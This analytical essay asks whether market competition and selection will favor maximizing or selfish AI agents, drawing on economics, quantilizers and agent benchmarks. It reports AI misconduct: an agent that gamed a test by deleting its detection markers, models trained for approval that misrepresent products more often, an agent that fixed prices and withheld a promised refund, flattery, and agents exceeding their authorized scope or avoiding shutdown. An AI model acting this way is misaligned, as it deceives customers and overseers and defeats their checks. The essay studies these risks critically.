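Maximizing profit can also conflict with survival when survival depends on doing better than a rival. Mark Schaffer pointed out in 1989 that a company with market power may survive by giving up some profit if this costs its competitor more.

Suppose two companies sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is 12 minus their combined output. If both produce 4 units, each earns 4 × 4 = 16, and neither can earn more by changing its own output. If one company raises its output to 6, the profit per unit falls to 2, so that company earns 12 and its rival earns 8. A profit maximizer would not make this change, but if the less profitable company goes out of business, the one that raised its output survives. If both produce 6, neither earns a profit, and a company that changes its output earns less than its rival.

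The effect fades when there are many small companies, because each has little influence on the price. It could matter more among a few AI developers, who could gain on their rivals by cutting prices below the most profitable level. But Schaffer's argument applies only if survival depends on relative profit, and two developers that both make money can both survive.

### How quickly bad companies disappear

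Inefficient companies can survive for a long time. In 2008, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson published a study of American factories making fairly uniform products, such as concrete, coffee and cardboard boxes. They had data on physical output as well as prices, so they could separate a factory's efficiency from how much customers would pay for its product. Efficient factories were more likely to survive, but differences in demand affected survival more than differences in efficiency did. A factory with loyal customers or little local competition could stay open even if it was inefficient.

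Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen (2007) interviewed managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and scored each company on 18 management practices, such as tracking performance and rewarding good work. Well-managed companies were more productive and more likely to survive. But many very badly managed companies were still in business, especially where competition was weak or where a family had passed control to the eldest son.

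These comparisons cannot rule out that good companies find it easier to adopt good practices. In a more convincing later experiment, Bloom and other economists gave free management advice to randomly chosen textile plants in India, and productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year compared with the other plants. The companies had been missing large gains without going out of business. Selection therefore seems real but slow, at least in manufacturing. A deployer could probably use a somewhat inferior AI agent for years without failing because of it.

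### Hendrycks's argument about AI agents

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that natural selection can apply to AI agents themselves. He used three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI agents can meet all three, since companies will use many different agents, base new versions on old ones and copy the ones that work best.

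Hendrycks then argued that competition will favor selfish agents, meaning those whose behavior helps them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. For example, a company is more likely to keep an agent that has become part of its daily operations than one that is simple to switch off. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it may make more money. Even if some developers build agents without these traits, he expected other developers' agents to outcompete them.

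He argued that competition already erodes safety, citing the move from rule-based programs that people could inspect to deep learning, which works better but is much harder to understand. He also expected companies to hand more decisions to AI as their confidence in it grew, because those that refused would fall behind. AI generations could be so short that traits which take thousands of years to spread among animals might spread very quickly among AIs.

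How people respond to the advantage matters more than its size. Suppose 10 percent of agents are hard to switch off, and companies make 10 percent more copies of them than of other agents in each generation. After 50 generations, these agents make up 93 percent of the total. But if developers also find and withdraw a tenth of them in each generation, their relative growth factor is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and their share falls to about 6 percent over the same period.

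### Breeding and running wild

Boudry and Friederich's main dispute with Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*, a philosophical reply published in 2025, is over whether developers would remove such agents. They accept that AI systems can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but observe that dogs do too. Many breeds are gentle and obedient because people chose which dogs reproduced and got rid of aggressive ones. Natural selection tends to produce selfish animals when nobody is choosing, and Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks moved from the broad definition of selection to this narrower one without justifying it.

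AI systems are domesticated by their test as long as people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. AI development also differs from biological evolution because developers borrow ideas from one another's systems and redesign large parts at once, which makes it harder for a trait to build up gradually along one line of descent.

Competition does not always make a technology more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich note that flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. They accept that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and even its makers don't fully understand it. But plant and animal breeders also worked for centuries without understanding genes. Domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, however, because an army could breed them to be lethal.

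This is a good reply to the claim that competition alone makes agents selfish, but it is less reassuring about traits that buyers cannot see, or that help the buyer and hurt someone else. An airline that cuts corners puts its own customers at risk of death, whereas a company that buys an agent may profit when the agent misleads other people.

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that deception would let selfish agents escape removal. They argue that an agent that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, and that developers would have to miss the trait over many generations. But misleading behavior can begin without a selfish goal. Hendrycks points out that people reward an AI based on what they believe is true, which can favor an AI that tells them what they want to hear. The flattering GPT-4o update supports both sides, because users' ratings helped produce it but OpenAI began withdrawing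 it within days.

Both sides agree about what would happen if people lost control of copying. Boudry and Friederich expect that AI systems would seek dominance and resist being switched off if they reproduced on their own and competed for computing power over many generations. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people choose the goals of selection and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without them. In a statement from Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller warns that evolving AI would be particularly hard to control. Boudry replies in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that such a scenario is further away than the paper suggests.

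### Experiments with breeding AI

So far, the experiments look like breeding, because people chose the tests and the programs did not spread by themselves. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which vary the instructions given to a model, test the results and keep the best versions. AutoML-Zero did the same with short programs and rediscovered some basic methods of machine learning.

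The *Darwin Gödel Machine* applied this approach to whole programming agents. Researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI presented it in 2025. The system repeatedly picked an agent from an archive, had it rewrite its own code, and tested the new version on programming problems. The best agent's success rate on one set of problems rose from 20 to 50 percent, while the underlying language model stayed the same.

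In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to breed agents that would stop falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect these claims. This is good evidence that selection can favor a high score over the behavior the breeder wanted, even when people control every copy. It is not evidence that agents develop a drive to survive, since the agent only had to do well on the test.

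### What selection acts on

The consequences of selection for AI agents depend on what people copy and why.

| What is copied | Who chooses | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A company's methods | Competitors, investors and customers | The company's apparent success |
| An AI model | Developers and deployers | Test scores, price and observed results |
| An agent's instructions | Deployers | Results on their own work |
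| An agent that copies itself | Nobody | Its ability to get computing power and avoid removal |

Business failures do little to eliminate AI agents that do not maximize. Suppose an AI agent does work that accounts for 2 percent of a retailer's costs, and an agent that maximizes would do it for 10 percent less. Switching would cut the retailer's total costs by only 0.2 percent, and companies have survived much larger inefficiencies.

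A deployer can change its agent without going bankrupt first, and switching is easy on a service like Vercel. Deployers' choices can therefore eliminate agents much faster than competition among deployers can. This kind of selection is also closer to breeding, because a person decides which agent to keep.

A deployer cannot see an agent's goals, so it selects on behavior. Suppose one customer support agent tries to get the highest possible customer rating, while another stops once it has solved the problem. If both solve the same questions at the same cost, the deployer has no reason to prefer either. If the maximizer uses more computing power on answers that were already good enough, the deployer has a reason to drop it. The maximizer gains an advantage only where its extra effort produces something the deployer notices and values.

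When losses are rare, the worse agent can look better. Suppose an aggressive agent saves a company $1,000 a month more than a cautious one, but has a 1 percent chance each month of causing a $1 million loss. On average, it leaves the company $9,000 a month worse off. Yet there is an 89 percent chance that no such loss occurs in the first year, and the aggressive agent then appears to have saved $12,000. If other companies copy whichever agent did best over that year, the aggressive one will probably spread before it causes a loss.

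## From convex returns to agents that maximize

A deployer that copies whichever agent earned the most may end up with a maximizer, but convex returns lead to that outcome only if three conditions hold. Each further improvement has to earn the deployer more than the last. The deployer, or the developer of its model, has to turn that payoff into instructions or a training objective that always favors a higher score. The agent has to look for the highest-scoring option rather than follow a habit that happened to score well in training.

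People use "maximize" to mean different things. Suppose an engineering firm uses an AI agent to enter a bridge-design contest. With a better model, the firm may get a better design from the same number of attempts. A harder-working agent might compare 1,000 designs instead of ten. An agent with an unbounded goal would still prefer a slightly better design however many it had compared, so it could always use more computing power. The firm wants a better design and may pay for extra attempts, but it gains nothing from an agent that tries to keep going after the deadline.

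### From the market to the agent's task

Even in a market with steep payoffs, the payoff from an agent's own work is often flat. A drug company in a patent race also has to check invoices and book travel, and it gains almost nothing extra when an agent does these jobs brilliantly rather than adequately. If an outside laboratory tests the company's compounds for a fixed fee, the laboratory earns no more for exceeding the agreed standard.

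Developers also sell the same model to customers with very different payoffs, such as one who designs drugs and another who answers questions about parcels. This gives developers a reason to let customers choose how hard the model works, for example with a setting for how much it reasons before answering. The drug company can then pay for more effort without the developer building an unbounded goal into the model.

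### What a quantilizer gives up

A deployer in a contest might still reject any agent that settles for less than the best option. Quantilizers make it possible to calculate what such an agent gives up. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined them in a paper for a 2016 workshop, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her paper. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps a top fraction, such as the best 10 percent, and picks one at random.

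This limits the harm the agent can do. Keeping only a tenth of the distribution makes each remaining action ten times as likely. If 1 in 10,000 of the actions a person might take would be disastrous, the quantilizer takes a disastrous one at most 1 time in 1,000. Taylor proved that choosing from the top fraction *q* multiplies the expected harm by at most 1/*q*.

The limit is only as good as the base distribution. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to base it on human behavior, which is that people writing an objective may forget some possible failures but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. The limit also weakens over many steps. An agent that picks each of five steps from the top 10 percent of options for that step can make a harmful sequence up to 100,000 (10⁵) times as likely. This may be one reason ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated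 games, a weakness MIRI acknowledges.

Suppose the quality of possible bridge designs follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A maximizer draws 1,000 designs and enters the best one, while a rival firm's quantilizer picks from the top of the same distribution. The table compares the two.

| Agent | Average quality | Share of the maximizer's gain | Chance of beating such a maximizer | Harm multiplied by at most |
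|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, top 50% | 0.80 | 25% | 0.2% | 2 |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 1.75 | 54% | 1% | 10 |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | 2.67 | 82% | 10% | 100 |
| Best of 1,000 | 3.24 | 100% | 50% | 1,000 |

If the firm's payoff rises in proportion to quality, the top-10-percent quantilizer keeps 54 percent of the maximizer's gain. If the payoff is the square of quality, it keeps 31 percent. In a winner-take-all contest against the maximizer, it wins only about 1 percent of the time. If *u* is the share of all designs that are worse than the quantilizer's choice, the maximizer's 1,000 draws are all worse than that choice with probability *u*¹⁰⁰⁰. Averaged over all *u* between 0.9 and 1, this probability is about 10/1,001.

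Two firms that both used this quantilizer would each win half the time. But either could switch to the best of 1,000 and win 99 percent of the time. They therefore face the same dilemma as the trading firms that both bought a faster tool. If the example's assumptions hold, this is a good argument that winner-take-all prizes penalize limited agents.

### Changing the assumptions

The example treats the 1,000 designs as independent. Suppose instead that they are ten ideas, each in 100 nearly identical versions. The best design then scores only 1.54 on average, and the top 10 percent consists of the 100 versions of the best idea. If the quantilizer ranks its own separate set of this kind, it does as well as the maximizer and wins half the time.

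The example also assumes that the scores are accurate. If random errors in the scores vary as much as true quality does, luck decides more contests, and the quantilizer's chance of winning rises to about 16 percent.

Errors that produce very high scores are much worse for the maximizer. Suppose 1 in 1,000 designs is worthless (quality 0) but gets the top score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring software. The maximizer has a 63 percent chance of drawing at least one such design, and if it does, it enters one. The quantilizer enters one only 1 percent of the time. The quantilizer's entries now have an average quality of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for the maximizer's, and they win about 63 percent of contests if the judges can see true quality.

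Finally, the example has no penalty for harm. Suppose the prize is $100, and 1 in 10,000 designs wins by breaking the law. The maximizer enters an illegal design 9.5 percent of the time and the quantilizer 0.1 percent. The maximizer earns about $98 more in prizes per contest, so the quantilizer is the better choice only if the average penalty per illegal design exceeds about $1,040. If the authorities catch half of the offenders, the fine has to be twice as high.

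### A threshold set by a rival

An agent could take the first design above a threshold instead of ranking designs. To find one in the top 10 percent, it needs to look at about ten. If the threshold is 3.24, the average result of a rival that picks the best of 1,000, it needs to look at about 1,700. The design it finds will average about 3.5, and the rival then has to look at more than 4,000 to beat it. The contest therefore makes both agents search as hard as maximizers, even though each stops when it finds a design that is good enough.

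The cost of searching limits this. Suppose two firms compete for a $100 prize, and each design costs 1 cent to generate and score. A firm that compares *N* designs while its rival compares *M* wins with probability *N*/(*N* + *M*). One more design therefore adds 100*M*/(*N* + *M*)² dollars to its expected prize. If both firms search until this gain equals the 1 cent cost, each compares 2,500 designs and spends $25.

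Doubling the prize doubles each firm's search to 5,000 designs. A winner-take-all prize thus gives both firms a reason to buy agents that search more, but each firm also wants its agent to stop at a definite point. An agent that kept searching at 1 cent per design would eventually cost more than the prize.

### Agents that aim for a target

Jobst Heitzig and his co-authors proposed aspiration-based agents, which aim for a set average result instead of the highest one. At each step, the agent works out the lowest and highest average results it could still achieve. It chooses an action that keeps the target within reach and then adjusts the target for the remaining steps.

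Suppose a sales agent has two days to earn $700, and each day it can follow a cautious plan that earns $200 or a bold one that earns $500. A maximizer follows the bold plan twice and earns $1,000. A satisficer with a threshold of $700 may do the same, because $1,000 also meets the threshold. An aspiration-based agent aims for exactly $700, so if it earns $500 on the first day, it aims for $200 on the second.

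Usually several plans meet the target, so the designer can add a safety rule for choosing among them, such as preferring plans with few side effects or predictable results. Predictability matters because a plan with a 7 percent chance of earning $10,000, and nothing otherwise, also meets a target of $700 on average.

An agent that aims to earn only $700 suits a deployer that needs that much and gains little from more. In a winner-take-all contest against a rival that earns $800, the agent wins nothing, so its owner would raise the target. Once the target is the most the agent could earn, the agent has to act like a maximizer. A bounded goal can still be dangerous, because an agent that is $200 short of its target has a reason to avoid being switched off before reaching it.

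### Training models to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train models to compete for an audience. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: sales, elections and social media. In the sales task, the model wrote competing pitches for real electronics products, and another AI model, playing 20 different customers, chose between them. One method trained the model on the pitches that most customers preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the customers' comments.

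With the first method, Llama's pitches beat those of the untrained model in 56.3 percent of comparisons, and misrepresentation became 5.7 percent more common. With the second, they won 55.9 percent, and misrepresentation became 14.0 percent more common. El and Zou's abstract reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from the first method and the deception figure from the second. The 14.0 percent rise was small in absolute terms, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches per 1,000.

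Human judges preferred the pitches from the second method in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain extended beyond simulated customers. Deception of some kind became more common in most tests, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. This is good evidence that training for an audience's approval can override an instruction.

El and Zou's study is weaker evidence that deception is what makes a model win. Qwen's sales barely changed, while its rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent. On social media, Llama became more popular while its rate of disinformation fell from 7.8 to as little as 5.5 percent. The study also can't show that convex returns were responsible, because it did not compare this training with a reward that rose in proportion to sales. A model that has learned to write misleading pitches doesn't necessarily have an unbounded goal, since it writes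 one pitch and stops.

### Agents that run a business

An agent told to make money may not be able to do it. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had AI agents run a simulated vending machine over a long period. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock the machine, looked for a support team that did not exist and announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging fees, the model sent an emergency complaint about them.

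Later models were much better at the task and also more ruthless. Andon Labs added Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version where several agents run rival machines at the same location. In February 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, organized price-fixing with its competitors. In the version without rivals, the same model promised a customer a refund and did not pay it. Andon Labs chose the instruction, so these results show how a capable agent may respond to being told to maximize, but not whether real businesses would give that instruction.

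Even recent agents can do worse than simple rules. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five agents on a network of vending machines that shared a warehouse, where every restocking visit cost money. Four of them did worse than a rule-based program for managing inventory. Such programs often reorder when stock drops below a set level, so a deployer that wants the highest profit may sometimes do better with a rule like this than with an agent that tries to find the best action.

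In *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), 20 language models competed as retailers. Each started with 22,500 units of money, bid for scarce goods in auctions, and then set prices and wrote a slogan. Over ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average profit of 36,589, about 22 times the median. The top four models made about 73 percent of all profits.

Zheng and colleagues describe this as "winner-take-most", but their index of the top four retailers' share rose only from 23 to 33 percent. The two results are consistent if the index measures total wealth, since every retailer began with the same amount of money. Six rounds of trading are too few to show whether the leaders would have taken over the market.

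The models in *Market-Bench* were prompted for valid bids, prices and slogans, but were never told to maximize profit. Differences in profit came largely from basic competence. Profit was closely related to how much of customers' demand a model could fill as a retailer, and one model earned nothing because it never produced a valid bid. But OpenAI's o3 filled the largest share of demand and made little more than a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's profit. Such a market may therefore reward a better model without rewarding an agent that works harder or has an unbounded goal.

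### Turning down a profitable price cut

In a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, an agent trying to win should undercut its rival. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that language models sometimes refuse to do this. Their simulated customers bought 1,000 units per period from the cheapest seller if the price was at most 36 cents (assuming prices are in dollars). Each unit cost 10 cents to supply.

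If two sellers both charge 36 cents, each sells 500 units and makes a profit of $130 per period. One of them could cut its price to 34.7 cents, take every customer and make $247. But if the cut starts a price war that ends with both charging 11.3 cents, each makes only $6.50 per period. In that case, the seller that cut its price gains an extra $117 once and loses $123.50 in every later period.

Agents that saw their rival's past prices and chose a new price each period often kept prices high. In their written notes, they sometimes rejected a profitable price cut because the rival might respond with lower prices. Bichler and colleagues caution that such notes may not reflect how a model reached its decision. If the notes are accurate, the agents were not satisficing, since they gave up a sale to earn more in the long run.

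In another setup, the same underlying model received only a summary of its own results and updated its prices every 25 or 50 periods. Competition between two copies pushed prices close to cost, and customers kept 95 percent of the gains from trade, compared with 15 percent in the high-price setup. One of the low-price versions had the same profit-oriented prompt as the high-price agents. When the researchers changed one feature at a time, the information the agents received made the most difference.

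An agent that kept its price high could still earn less than its rival. In one run, an agent held its price at 36 cents while a rival with a different setup charged slightly less in a third of the last 100 periods and earned 66 percent of the profit. This was a single run in a simple market, but together with the repeated experiments it shows that neither a winner-take-all payoff nor an instruction to seek profit is enough to predict an agent's decision rule.

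### Liability, reliability and speed

Real companies also face penalties that these simulations leave out. Anthropic tells investors that people could sue it over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Liability gives developers and deployers a reason to restrain agents, but it works poorly when nobody can trace the harm or the victims are spread across the public.

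Damage to an industry's reputation creates a similar problem. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any developer's frontier model could lead to a public backlash and regulation that hurt Anthropic too. Suppose an incident would cost the industry $10 billion, and the developer responsible would bear $2 billion of that. That developer has a financial reason to spend only up to $2 billion on prevention, although prevention is worth $10 billion to the industry.

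Customers' demand for reliability is a more direct pressure, and convex returns can strengthen it. One unauthorized action can ruin a long task, just as one wrong step can. Cutting the chance of such an action from 0.1 to 0.01 percent per step raises the share of 1,000-step tasks an agent finishes from 37 to 90 percent. A developer that sells agents for long tasks can therefore earn much more by making them stay within their instructions.

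OpenAI gave up a release over this kind of problem in September 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The decision shows that a leading developer will sometimes hold back a new model because of how it behaves. OpenAI may have faced only a delay, though, since thezvi was already expecting a version 6.2 soon after Anthropic filed its prospectus. OpenAI may also have been worried about regulators and its reputation, so we can't tell how much customers' demand for reliability contributed.

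Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic believes the market will reward reliable and trustworthy AI, but calls the returns on its safety spending unclear. According to TechCentral.ie, Anthropic also warns that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without similar limits.

Anthropic's behavior suggests it takes this cost seriously. Wang and Soni note that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September calling for the industry to pace frontier development, and that the company released a new Opus model ten days later. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

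This is evidence of pressure on developers to release better models quickly, not to give agents unbounded goals. Longer safety tests delay a release, and a delay is expensive when most revenue comes from models less than six months old. A spending limit or a rule that an agent must stop when it finishes a task need not delay a release, and for threshold work such as customer support it may cost the deployer almost nothing.
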